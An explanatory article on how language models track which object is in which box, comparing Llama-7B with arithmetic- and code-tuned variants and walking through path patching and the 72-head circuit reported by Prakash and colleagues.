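# Entity-tracking circuits in language models and how fine-tuning strengthens them

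## The box task and the parts of a transformer it tests

Entity tracking is the ability to work out from a text what is currently true of the things it mentions. For example, if a recipe says to put flour in a bowl and then move half of the mixture to a tin, the cook has to keep track of what the bowl and the tin each contain. Language models can also do this, but not consistently.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion adjustable numbers (its weights), with further-trained versions of the same model, two of which had been trained further only on arithmetic. Each model read a text that said which object was in which box, and then had to give the contents of one box. The base model answered 66% of 500 questions correctly and both arithmetic versions answered 82%, a gap much larger than the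 sampling error of about two percentage points. Arithmetic has nothing to do with boxes, so Prakash and colleagues looked inside the models to find out whether the further-trained versions reach the answer by a new route or by an improved version of the old one.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the test. A passage opens with a description of seven boxes, numbered 0 to 6, each of which can hold up to three objects. Up to twelve operations follow. *Put* adds a new object to a box, *remove* takes an object out, and *move* carries an object from one box to another. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, and the model has to finish it. A passage in this format looks like this:

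> Box 0 contains the clock, Box 1 contains the shoe and the letter, Box 2 contains the drum, Box 3 contains the brush and the coin and the rope, Box 4 contains the lamp, Box 5 contains the cup, Box 6 contains the key and the candle. Move the key from Box 6 to Box 0. Put the ball into Box 2. Move the drum from Box 2 to Box 6. Remove the coin from Box 3. Box 6 contains ___

The answer is the candle and the drum. Two of the four operations involve Box 6, and the other two are distractions. A model that repeats the opening description would answer "the key and the candle". This counts as wrong because Kim and Schuster accept an answer only if it names every object in the box and no others, though the order does not matter.

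They used a program to generate 2,200 scenarios of twelve operations each, with objects drawn from a list of 100 everyday items that fit in a box. They asked about each of the seven boxes before the first operation and after every operation, so each scenario yields 7 × 13 = 91 questions.

The box task is deliberately artificial because in real recipes eggs usually end up in a bowl, and a model that has seen many recipes can predict this without following the one at hand. Single words can also give the answer away. Li, Nye and Andreas tested tracking in 2021 with passages about seven beakers of coloured liquid, and reported that a probing classifier (a small program that learns to read a fact from a model's internal numbers) recovered the state of 75–76% of the beakers. Kim and Schuster found that in 87.6% of these cases the beaker was either unchanged since the opening description or empty,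 often after an instruction to drain it. On the remaining 12.4% the classifier was right 3.1% of the time. The box task therefore has no operation that simply empties a box, and Kim and Schuster report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the box. They also compare models with a fairly strong guesser, which picks zero to three objects from those that appeared in the same clause as the box.

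Some researchers doubt that the task resembles reading. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) calls it the most influential earlier test of tracking, but argues that following objects through numbered boxes is fundamentally different from the updating that people do, without instructions, as they take in a story. Kim and Schuster had anticipated a related complaint, that seven boxes exceed most people's short-term memory. They replied that a transformer can look back at any earlier word, so it should be compared with a person who can reread the text, and they had no trouble with the task themselves under that condition. The rigid format makes it easier to study a model's internals, because an experimenter can change one letter or one object and leave everything else the same.

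### The version without operations

Prakash and colleagues cut the task down further. They kept the seven boxes, gave each a random letter and a single object, and dropped the operations. They also reversed the order of each statement, so that the object comes before the box:

> The apple is in Box F, the drum is in Box K, the cup is in Box R, the coin is in Box B, the lamp is in Box T, the shoe is in Box M, the rope is in Box D. Box R contains the

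The next word should be "cup". A model that picked at random among the seven objects would be right one time in seven, or 14%, which is the chance level Prakash and colleagues use.

Reversing the order removes a shortcut. In Kim and Schuster's order, the description would include "Box R contains the cup" and the prompt would end with "Box R contains the". A model could then succeed by finding the longest earlier match for the prompt's ending and copying what came next. This method works on any repeated text, such as a telephone number, and doesn't require tracking what each box contains. With the object first, the words "Box R contains the" occur only at the end, so a model has to connect them with a statement that is worded differently.

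There is some evidence that the shortcut matters. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested Llama-7B on the original format. For boxes that no operation had touched, it was right 97.9% of the time, compared with the 66% that Prakash and colleagues measured on their version. The comparison is loose because Kim and colleagues also put two solved examples in the prompt and forced the output into a fixed format, but the difference is in the expected direction.

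The cut-down version leaves out changes to the boxes' contents. Kim and colleagues treat the cases without operations as trivial, and on the original task with operations, the arithmetic training helped Llama-7B only marginally. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prefer the word "binding" for the ability to store and use a fixed pairing of object and box, and regard it as a prerequisite for tracking. So the 66% and the 82% measure how well a model looks up a pairing that never changes.

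### How a transformer carries a fact from one word to another

Llama-7B is a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 32,000. Common nouns are often a single token, while rare ones are often split into several. Single-token objects are convenient in the box task because the model can then give the whole answer in one prediction.

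The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and processes these vectors in 32 successive layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Each layer has two parts. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Since the box task largely requires moving a fact from one place in the text to another, Prakash and colleagues concentrated on attention and left all the MLPs running.

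Attention consists of heads, 32 in each layer and 1,024 in the whole of Llama-7B. A head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position. The *query* $q$ expresses what the head is searching for from that position, the *key* $k$ expresses what the position offers to a search, and the *value* $v$ is the material that the head will copy if the search lands there. For position $t$ the head compares its query with the key of every position $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and writes a weighted mixture of values back into the stream:

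$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_{s \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors (128 in Llama-7B), softmax turns the scores into weights, and the matrix $W_O$ converts the mixture back to the width of the stream. If nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head in effect copies information from that token to the current one.

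The object-first order also matters because information in a transformer moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "the cup is in Box R", "cup" comes before "R", so the vector at "cup" cannot contain the fact that the cup is in Box R. An attention head that searched the object tokens for one marked "R" would therefore find none. The model can combine the object and the box label only at "R" or a later token.

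A single attention head is seldom enough. The prompt ends with the token "the", which doesn't identify the box in question, so a head at that position can't choose among the seven objects unless a head in an earlier layer has copied information about "Box R" into the stream there. The later head computes its query from that stream. This is called Q-composition: one head's output changes another head's query, and therefore *where* it attends. In V-composition, the earlier head writes to the position from which the later head copies. The later head may attend to the same token as before, but that token's value now includes the new information, which changes *what* the head copies. An earlier head can also change a later head's keys in the same way. Chains of such steps let a transformer carry out procedures that no single head could.

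After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into 32,000 scores, called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so "cup" is the most probable next token if its logit is the highest. Because each head adds its output to the model's vectors, a head can raise the logit of "cup" directly, by adding a suitable vector at the last position, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do.

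### Fine-tuning, with and without LoRA

Developers pretrain a base model by running it on a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusting every weight a little to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, narrower dataset. Full fine-tuning may change all seven billion weights.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way. It freezes a table of weights $W$ and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin tables, so that the model uses

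$$W' = W + BA$$

in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, say, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The correction can still touch every entry of $W$, but only in patterns that sixteen directions are able to express.

If a LoRA model used the same internal machinery as its base model, the reason might be that LoRA leaves little room for new machinery. Prakash and colleagues therefore examined two arithmetic models trained on the same synthetic data: Goat-7B, which was fine-tuned with LoRA, and FLoat-7B, which was fine-tuned without it, so that all the weights could change. They also included Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations that users of a chatbot had shared. It scored 67% on the box task, hardly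 better than the base model.

### Activation patching

To find out which heads matter, researchers intervene in the computation. The basic tool is activation patching, which takes a component's output from one run of the model and inserts it into another. Two shortened prompts show how it works:

> (1) The apple is in Box F, the drum is in Box K, the cup is in Box R. Box F contains the
>
> (2) The apple is in Box F, the drum is in Box K, the cup is in Box R. Box R contains the

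The correct answers to prompts 1 and 2 are "apple" and "cup". The experimenter runs the model on prompt 2 and stores the output of one head at the final token, then runs it on prompt 1, replacing that head's output with the stored one before the later layers run. If the prediction shifts from "apple" towards "cup", the head's output carried information about which box the question concerned, and the rest of the model used it. If "apple" stays as probable as before, the head probably does not matter for this distinction, but this result can mislead because models sometimes contain backup heads that become active only when others fail.

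The choice of the second prompt determines what a patch can show. If patching a head changes the answer to "cup" in this example, the head might carry the word "cup", the letter R, or the wanted object's position, third in the list, since all three lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a second prompt with different objects and letters. Patching a head that carries the object itself would then produce a word that isn't in prompt 1, while patching a head that carries the position would still produce "cup".

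Ordinary patching runs one model on two inputs. On their project page, Prakash and colleagues contrast this with cross-model patching, which runs two models on the same input and copies the output of a head from one model into the other.

### What a circuit claim says

A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. Tang and colleagues define it as an end-to-end causal graph of model components. Prakash and colleagues treat each member of the set as an attention head at a particular token position, so head 3 of layer 21 at the last token and the same head at another token are different members. Arrows show whether one member affects another through its query or value. The circuit they report for Llama-7B has 72 heads.

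Such a circuit claim is much stronger than saying that certain heads are active while the model answers. It implies that those heads, at those positions, are enough for the model to answer about as well as before with every other head disabled. It also includes the order in which information moves and the kind of composition that moves it, and patching the connections one at a time can show that either is wrong. A full account would also explain what information each group of heads carries.

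Accuracy scores alone cannot show how a model tracks entities. Llama-7B's accuracy could have risen from 66% to 82% because arithmetic training improved the heads it already used, added heads that do the same job, or produced a different procedure that is right more often. Two models can also both score 67% by different means. Kim and Schuster acknowledge that, with behavioural data alone, they cannot rule out that some other capacity, such as interpreting sentences compositionally, drives the differences between models.

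The rival explanations predict different results when an experimenter disables every head outside the base model's circuit. An arithmetic-trained model should keep most of its accuracy if it still relies on the heads in that circuit, but its accuracy should fall towards chance or below if it has built a new procedure elsewhere.

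## Which kinds of training improve tracking

Prakash and colleagues saw the rise in tracking accuracy from 66% to 82% after arithmetic training as consistent with earlier evidence that models trained on structured data track entities better. That earlier evidence came almost entirely from code and has held up fairly well since then, but the evidence for mathematics has become less clear.

### Code

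In 2023 Kim and Schuster ran the box task on eight models: three GPT-3 models and three later GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI, and two sizes of Flan-T5, a model tuned to follow instructions. Only the GPT-3.5 models could track boxes whose contents changed. GPT-3 failed even with 175 billion parameters, so size alone was not enough. Kim and Schuster suggested that the difference came from code. The GPT-3.5 models had been trained on both text and programs, and writing a correct program requires knowing what each variable currently holds.

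This was a hypothesis about models whose training OpenAI had barely described. Nobody outside the company knew how large the GPT-3.5 models were. Some of them had also received extra training on human feedback. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the GPT-3 models that failed had received the same kind of tuning as one of the GPT-3.5 models.

Kim and Schuster also fine-tuned T5, a smaller model pretrained mostly on text, on the box task. It learned to track entities to some extent, even with objects it had not seen in training and longer sequences of operations, though accuracy fell on the harder tests. They concluded that language models can learn to track entities, but that pretraining on text alone does not make this ability appear.

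In 2024, Kim and colleagues ran a better test of the code hypothesis. They used openly available models, pairing each one with a version of it that had been trained further on additional data. For code, they compared Llama 2 with Code Llama at three sizes, DeepSeek with DeepSeek-Coder, and Gemma with CodeGemma. For mathematics, they compared Llama-7B with FLoat-7B, Mistral with OpenMathMistral, DeepSeek-Coder with DeepSeek-Math, and Code Llama with Llemma.

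Each model had to write out the contents of all seven boxes. Small models often left boxes out or strayed from the format, so Kim and colleagues restricted the output to a fixed pattern, which by itself raised Llama 2 70B's score from 55% to 62%. They then sorted 5,012 questions by the number of operations that had affected the box, from none (1,303 questions) to seven (29 questions). The table below pools the questions with one or more operations, weighting each group by its size. Kim and Schuster devised the guesser in the last row.

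| Before → after further training | Added data | No operation on the box: accuracy (%) | One or more operations: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Code Llama 7B | code | 65.5 → 90.9 | 5.8 → 11.2 |
| Llama 2 13B → Code Llama 13B | code | 77.1 → 95.7 | 17.9 → 40.4 |
| Llama 2 70B → Code Llama 70B | code | 99.0 → 99.4 | 49.2 → 59.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek-Coder 7B | code | 71.8 → 97.2 | 6.5 → 38.4 |
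| Gemma 8B → CodeGemma 8B | code | 95.8 → 91.3 | 24.0 → 30.2 |
| Llama-7B → FLoat-7B | mathematics | 97.9 → 89.3 | 4.3 → 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B → OpenMathMistral 7B | mathematics | 96.0 → 90.9 | 28.0 → 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B → DeepSeek-Math 7B | mathematics | 97.2 → 98.9 | 38.4 → 41.5 |
| Code Llama 7B → Llemma 7B | mathematics | 90.9 → 84.7 | 11.2 → 16.4 |
| Code Llama 34B → Llemma 34B | mathematics | 94.7 → 95.2 | 45.5 → 47.9 |
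| Guesser | | 41.1 | 14.1 |

In all five pairs, the code-trained model did better than its base model on the boxes that had changed, but the gains varied widely. Code Llama 7B still does worse than the guessing baseline, while DeepSeek-Coder, at the same size, gained 32 points. DeepSeek-Coder was trained on about two trillion additional tokens of code, against 500 billion for Code Llama, so the amount of code may matter. Kim and colleagues suggest that both this and model size matter, but five pairs from three families are too few to separate the two effects.

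Another weakness of the pairs is that the models differ in the amount of training as well as the kind. Code Llama was trained on the same data as Llama 2 plus 500 billion more tokens. A control would be Llama 2 trained on 500 billion extra tokens of prose, but Kim and colleagues had no such model.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran the missing kind of control, though for other tasks. They trained 374-million-parameter models from scratch, five for each data mixture. In one series, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code rose from 0 to 90%. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of prose and added code until it made up half of the data. They also trained comparison models on the same total number of tokens, all of it prose.

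In one test, the models translated English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences that combined familiar phrases in new ways. When code was added on top of the prose, the best-fit line rose by 16.5 points between no code and all code. When more prose was added instead, the line fell by about 5 points, so the benefit on this task came from the code and not just from more data. More code also improved multi-digit arithmetic, but it made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones and at some questions about general knowledge and word structure. Petty and colleagues also tested the models on the multiple-choice tasks in BigBench, a large collection of varied tests. With the total amount of data fixed, more code widened the spread of results and raised the best quarter of them, but they found no significant change in the average.

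They did not measure entity tracking. Their results make the code explanation more plausible, since the box task also involves exact bookkeeping in a rigid format, but the models are small and the resemblance between the tasks is only a guess. In 2026, Tang and colleagues still cite it as established that code training improves entity tracking. Kim and colleagues established this only for the pairs they compared, and they did not control for the amount of training.

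### Mathematics

Training on mathematics gave less consistent results. It made the Mistral model worse at tracking but improved the DeepSeek and Llemma models by two to five points on changed boxes, though those two had already been trained on a lot of code. Kim and colleagues concluded that mathematics training gives at best a marginal gain.

They cautioned against concluding too much from this. OpenMathMistral's dataset of 1.8 million machine-generated solutions to mathematics problems takes up 1.5 gigabytes, far less than the code used to train Code Llama. DeepSeek-Math learned from a more comparable 120 billion tokens, but no model in the comparison learned from that much mathematics without also learning from code. The data also differ in kind, since FLoat-7B and OpenMathMistral learned from synthetic problems formatted as instructions and answers, while Llemma and DeepSeek-Math learned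 from naturally occurring mathematical text.

The Llama-7B pair matters most here because Prakash and colleagues reported a 16-point gain for it. When Kim and colleagues tested the published copy of FLoat-7B, it scored slightly lower overall than the base model, 27.6% against 28.7%. FLoat-7B did better on boxes whose contents had changed, but only by 1.5 points, and both models scored far below the guesser.

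The breakdown by number of operations suggests that both models may have been mostly repeating the opening description of each box. When exactly one operation had affected a box, Llama-7B was right 0.7% of the time and FLoat-7B 1.6%. With two operations, they were right 10.5% and 12.4% of the time, which is odd if the task gets harder with each operation. A model that repeated the opening description would produce this pattern. A single operation always changes what is in the box, so the opening description is always wrong, but a second operation sometimes undoes the first, as when someone puts a ball in a box and then takes it out again. If both models were mostly copying, the questions with operations provide little evidence about whether arithmetic training improved tracking, because neither model was tracking changes.

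Both groups tested the same two models, and FLoat-7B's weights are the same in both studies, so the disagreement can't come from the model family or from a difference between synthetic arithmetic and mathematical prose as training data. The original gain is unlikely to come from chance in one training run, because Goat-7B, which was trained in a separate run, also reached 82%.

The two studies found opposite effects of arithmetic training, and this is only partly because Prakash and colleagues left out the operations. Kim and colleagues also asked about boxes that no operation had touched, where the answer again comes down to looking up a fixed pairing. On these 1,303 questions, arithmetic training lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 89.3%.

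The remaining explanation is the format of the task. The two versions differ in word order, box labels, number of objects per box and answer length, and only Kim and colleagues' version includes solved examples and operations on other boxes. Kim and colleagues note that the two sets of numbers should not be expected to match because the tasks differ, but neither group tested which difference matters.

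Word order seems the most likely reason that only one study found a gain. The copying shortcut works when the box comes first, and Llama-7B already scored 98% with that order, so it had almost no room to improve. A gain can show up when the object comes first.

This account does not explain why FLoat-7B got worse on the original format. Training on arithmetic questions may have made it worse at following solved examples, but that is a guess, as is the account of word order.

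Format can affect tracking scores. The original Llama-7B scored 97.9% on untouched boxes, while its successor, Llama 2 7B, scored 65.5% on the same questions. It seems unlikely that the newer model is really so much worse at looking up a sentence, so the format may explain some of the gap. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that format also strongly affects results on a different set of tracking tasks. For this reason, it presents each task in six formats and scores every pretrained model on its best one.

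A small experiment could settle the question by testing Llama-7B, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on the same scenarios, varying whether the box or the object comes first, whether solved examples are included, and whether the scenarios contain operations. Until someone runs it, the safest description of the 16-point gain is that arithmetic training improved the lookup of a fixed pairing in one particular format. The mechanism behind the gain is still worth studying, but the gain is weak evidence that training on mathematics improves entity tracking in general.

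### Conversation and instructions

Developers usually train a pretrained model further on instructions, conversations or human preferences to make it more useful as an assistant. Kim and colleagues call all of these methods alignment tuning. Every base model they tested improved on changed boxes after alignment tuning. The smallest Llama 2 improved most, from 5.8% to 24.9%, while the 70B version went from 49.2% to 53.0%. Results varied among the models with extra code training. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 38.4% to 33.7% after instruction tuning, whereas Code Llama 70B rose from 59.4% to 64.9%, the best result in the study. Code Llama 13B improved on boxes with one or two operations and got worse on those with three to six.

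On the version without operations, the conversation-tuned Vicuna-7B had gained only one point. Tuning for conversation therefore helped small models track boxes whose contents change but did almost nothing for fixed pairings, while tuning on arithmetic did the reverse. The comparison mixes different base models and tuning methods, so it can't establish a rule, but it is a reason not to treat "tracking" as a single score that a given kind of training raises or lowers.

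Some of the gain from alignment tuning may come from models getting better at answering in the required form. A study of stories published in August 2026 provides evidence for this.

### Stories, and whether code is necessary

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Karolina Drożdż and Micha Heilbron replaced the boxes with short stories. In a typical one, Lila tidies her room, puts a bookmark into a bag, moves it to a drawer and glances out of the window. The question is where the bookmark is now. People got stories with up to three objects and three locations, and the models also got stories with four of each.

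Drożdż and Heilbron asked the question in two ways. In the explicit version, people and models had to produce the location. In the implicit version, people chose between two options. For models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations of the story, one in which Lila later takes the bookmark from the right place and one in which she takes it from a wrong place. Guessing gives 50% on this version. They recruited 48 people and gave them 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After exclusions, people averaged 75% on the explicit version and 79% on the implicit one.

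On the implicit version, accuracy for the open Pythia models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Replacing the objects with invented words or absurd objects, such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three points, so the models were not relying on what usually goes in a drawer. On the explicit version, base models scored at or below chance. Instruction tuning of OLMo 2, another open family, raised explicit accuracy by up to 52 points but did not improve implicit accuracy, which fell from 88.5% to 78.0% in the 1B model. Drożdż and Heilbron take this to mean that tuning helps a model express what it has already tracked.

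The 410-million-parameter model is less than a tenth the size of the smallest model that Kim and colleagues found to track well, and it was trained on only 300 billion tokens, mostly ordinary text. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that the earlier work needed large models and a great deal of code because the box task resembles a program.

But the two tests also differ in difficulty. Choosing between two continuations is much easier than listing everything in a box, and a model could get some of the published examples right without tracking the object. In one, Dora puts a photo into a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it from a drawer that the story has never mentioned. A model could reject this continuation just because the drawer is new. Other examples use a location that the object has left, which is a better test. The results at 410 million parameters would be more convincing if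 they were reported separately for these two kinds of example.

The study also can't show that tracking emerges without code, because the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 include some, as Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge. Many base models in the earlier comparison were also trained on some code. Kim and colleagues note that developers now customarily add code to general training data, citing Llama 2 as an example. Their code pairs therefore compare models trained on some code with models trained on much more.

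Kim and colleagues' results are evidence against the strongest version of the belief. Without the extra code training, Llama 2 70B was right on 49% of the changed boxes and Mistral 7B on 28%, both well above the guesser's 14%. Large additional amounts of code improve performance on the box task, but models can beat the guesser without them. Finding out whether a model that has seen no code at all can learn to track would take controlled pretraining like that of Petty and colleagues, followed by a tracking test.

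## The circuit found in Llama-7B

Before asking what the arithmetic training had changed, Prakash and colleagues had to find the heads in the base model that look up which object is in which box. They used path patching, which Wang and colleagues had applied in 2022 to a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, to find the heads that complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

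### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later component uses its output. Path patching sends the replaced output to only one later component, so it tests the connection between the head and that component.

The test needs two prompts of the same form. The original prompt is an ordinary box task. The noise prompt has other objects, other box labels and a question about a randomly chosen box. Shortened to three boxes, a pair might look like this:

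> (original) The apple is in Box F, the drum is in Box K, the cup is in Box R. Box R contains the
>
> (noise) The coin is in Box T, the lamp is in Box B, the shoe is in Box M. Box T contains the

In the version that Wang and colleagues described, testing one connection takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Do the same with the noise prompt.
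3. Run the original prompt again, but give the sending head its output from the noise prompt and keep every other head at its stored output from the original prompt. Record what the receiver now takes in, for example its query vector. No other head can react, so the change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs in between.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded vector in the receiver, let everything after the receiver react normally, and read off the probability of "cup".

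If the receiver is the model's final output, the third run already gives the result.

Prakash and colleagues turned the result into a score. With $p_{\text{org}}$ for the probability of the correct word in the undisturbed run and $p_{\text{patch}}$ for its probability after the patch,

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{org}}}{p_{\text{org}}}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.60 and patching one connection lowers this to 0.45. The score is (0.45 − 0.60) / 0.60 = −0.25. A connection that lowers the probability to 0.59 scores about −0.02 and hardly matters. If the probability rises to 0.66, the score is +0.10, which means the head had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Dividing by the original probability puts confident and unconfident predictions on the same scale, so a fall from 0.20 to 0.15 also scores −0.25.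 The lowest possible score is −1.

The noise prompt changes the objects, the labels and the question at once, so a strongly negative score shows that a connection carries something the model needs, but not what that is. Because the two prompts share the same form, a head that only signals that an object name comes next would write much the same thing on both, so patching it would change little. The search therefore finds the heads that handle the details of a particular prompt, but it can miss heads that the model needs for every prompt of this kind.

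### Four stages, from the answer back to the boxes

Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit on 300 prompts, working backwards from the output. In the first stage, the receiver was the final logits. They called the heads with the most negative scores group A, and these heads attended mainly to the correct object. They then made group A the receiver and found the heads that fed it, group B. Two more rounds gave groups C and D.

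Two positions in the circuit hold the same letter. In the prompt about Box R, which the table uses as its example, one "R" is in the description ("the cup is in Box R") and the other is in the question ("Box R contains the"). Layers are numbered 0 to 31, and the last two columns come from the lists of heads that Prakash and colleagues publish.

| Group | Position | Attends mainly to | What it feeds | Heads found → kept | Layers |
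|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Value Fetcher | last token, "the" | the correct object, "cup" | the output | 50 → 40 | 14–29 |
| B, Position Transmitter | last token, "the" | "R" in the question | the queries of group A | 10 → 7 | 11–19 |
| C, Position Detector | "R" in the question | "R" in the description | the values of group B | 25 → 20 | 1–13 |
| D, Structure Reader | "R" in the description | its own statement, "the cup is in Box R" | the values of group C | 5 → 5 | 8–12 |

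The model runs these heads in the opposite order from the one in which the search found them. At the "R" in the description, the Structure Readers attend to the words of that statement and copy information from them into the residual stream. Later, at the "R" in the question, the Position Detectors attend back to the earlier "R", presumably by matching the letter, and copy information from its residual stream, including what the Structure Readers added. This is V-composition, because the earlier heads change what the later ones copy.

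The last token, "the", still contains no information about which box the question concerns. The Position Transmitters supply this by attending to the "R" in the question and copying from it, which is V-composition again. The Value Fetchers then compute their queries from the updated residual stream at "the", attend to "cup" and copy it, which raises the logit of "cup". This final link is Q-composition because the earlier heads change where the later ones attend.

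Prakash and colleagues found that the Value Fetchers copy the object from its own token, although the model could have solved the task by copying "cup" to the box label and then carrying it forward from label to label. They compare this result with Lieberum and colleagues' 2023 study of multiple-choice questions, in which the late heads also attended directly to the token that the model was about to output.

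The word "cup" comes before its box label, R, in the text, so its vector cannot contain the label. The Value Fetchers' queries instead pick out "cup" by its place in the list, as the next section explains.

The chain describes the groups of heads but does not hold for every head. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a head can use another head's output only if that head is in an earlier layer. The first Structure Readers are in layer 8, and eight of the twenty Position Detectors are in layers 1 to 8, so those eight cannot use a Structure Reader's output. They must copy something else from the "R" in the description, perhaps the letter itself or the output of MLPs or heads outside the circuit.

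Prakash and colleagues checked the route with attention knockout, a method Geva and colleagues introduced in 2023. They stopped all the heads at one position from attending to another position in every layer, then lifted the block one layer at a time to see where accuracy changed. The last token depended on the label in the question in earlier layers and on the correct object in later layers. Blocking a randomly chosen position did not reduce accuracy. In early layers, the label in the question depended on the same label in the description.

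These results match three of the four links and do not depend on patching scores or on the cutoff chosen for a ranked list. However, they cover whole positions, so they cannot confirm that the circuit contains the right individual heads. They also do not test the Structure Readers' attention within a statement.

### From 90 nodes to 72

Path patching produced an initial circuit of 90 nodes, each a head at one token position. Prakash and colleagues suspected some were redundant and removed them with a rule they call minimality, adapted from Wang and colleagues.

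Removing one head at a time would be a poor test. With fifty heads in group A doing similar work, the other forty-nine could cover for any one of them, and every head would look dispensable. The rule therefore removes some of the group first. For each head $v$ in the circuit, it takes a set $K$ of other heads from the same group, removes them, and measures how much $v$ adds to what is left:

$$\text{contribution of } v = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{a_{\text{without}}}$$

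Here $a_{\text{with}}$ is the circuit's accuracy on 500 prompts with only the heads in $K$ removed, and $a_{\text{without}}$ is its accuracy with $v$ removed as well. If accuracy is 52% without $K$ and 50% without both $K$ and $v$, the contribution of $v$ is 4%. Prakash and colleagues dropped every head that contributed less than 1%.

The choice of $K$ favours keeping a head $v$, because $K$ contains the heads whose removal makes $v$ matter most. To choose $K$, the researchers removed each other member of $v$'s group in turn, ranked those members by how much $v$ mattered without them, and put up to the top 30% into $K$.

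This step removed ten heads from group A, three from B, five from C and none from D. The final circuit has 72 nodes.

The 1% threshold is very small for a sample of 500 prompts. If the reduced circuit scores 50%, a head needs to add only three correct answers to be kept, and if it scores 20%, one is enough. Another sample of prompts would probably give a somewhat different list, so the 72 heads are best treated as a core of important heads plus some borderline ones.

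Some heads work at more than one position and count as a separate node at each. According to the published lists, head 23 of layer 11 is in groups B, C and D. Heads 0 and 14 of layer 13 are in both B and C, and head 23 of layer 12 is in both B and D. The 72 nodes therefore come from 67 distinct heads.

This also affects how small the circuit looks. In their slides, Prakash and colleagues count 55,296 possible nodes (1,024 heads times 54 token positions) and say that fewer than 0.1% of them recover the model's whole performance. The actual share is slightly higher, at 0.14% for the 75 nodes reported in the slides or 0.13% for the 72 in the paper. The circuit uses 67 of the 1,024 heads, or 6.5%. The percentage of nodes is much smaller partly because most positions in the prompt play no part in the circuit.

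### Is the circuit enough by itself?

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit performs without the model's other heads. Prakash and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output, and divided the remaining accuracy by the full model's accuracy. The circuit and the full model both answer 66% of the questions correctly, so faithfulness is 1.00.

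For comparison, they built ten random circuits with the same number of heads at each position. Their average accuracy was 0.00, far below the 14% that guessing would give, so models running on random circuits mostly did not name any of the objects in the prompt. This shows that the circuit's performance depends on which 72 nodes it contains. The test is weak, however, because a random selection is unlikely to leave a working route from the boxes to the answer. Random heads from the same layers as the real circuit would make a harder test.

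A circuit can also have a faithfulness of 1.00 without behaving exactly like the model, because the score compares two averages and the circuit could get different questions right. Each answers 66% of the questions correctly, so both might be right on as few as 32%.

Faithfulness can exceed 1. Prakash and colleagues later found a larger circuit of 175 nodes in Goat-7B and tested the same nodes in Llama-7B. Disabling the remaining heads raised the base model's accuracy from 66% to 77%, a faithfulness of 1.17. They suggest that some of those heads push the model away from the correct object, as Wang and colleagues had seen in GPT-2 small. If so, the 72-node circuit's faithfulness of 1.00 may combine two opposing effects, with the loss of helpful heads lowering accuracy and the loss of harmful ones raising it.

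### Where the circuit falls short

Completeness is a stricter test. If the circuit contains everything that matters, removing some of its heads should hurt the full model as much as it hurts the circuit. The shortfall, meaning the gap between the two reduced accuracies, should then be close to zero. There are too many sets of heads to test them all, so Prakash and colleagues removed each of the four groups in turn and also ten random selections of heads from the circuit.

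| Heads removed | Full model: accuracy (%) | Circuit alone: accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| A, Value Fetcher | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| B, Position Transmitter | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| C, Position Detector | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D, Structure Reader | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| Random selection (average of ten) | 11 | 0 | 10 |

The circuit fails this test for groups A and B. Without the Value Fetchers, the circuit scores 0%, but the full model still scores 19%, a little above guessing. Without the Position Transmitters, the full model scores 23%. Some heads outside the circuit must be contributing, and Prakash and colleagues accept that the circuit is not perfectly complete.

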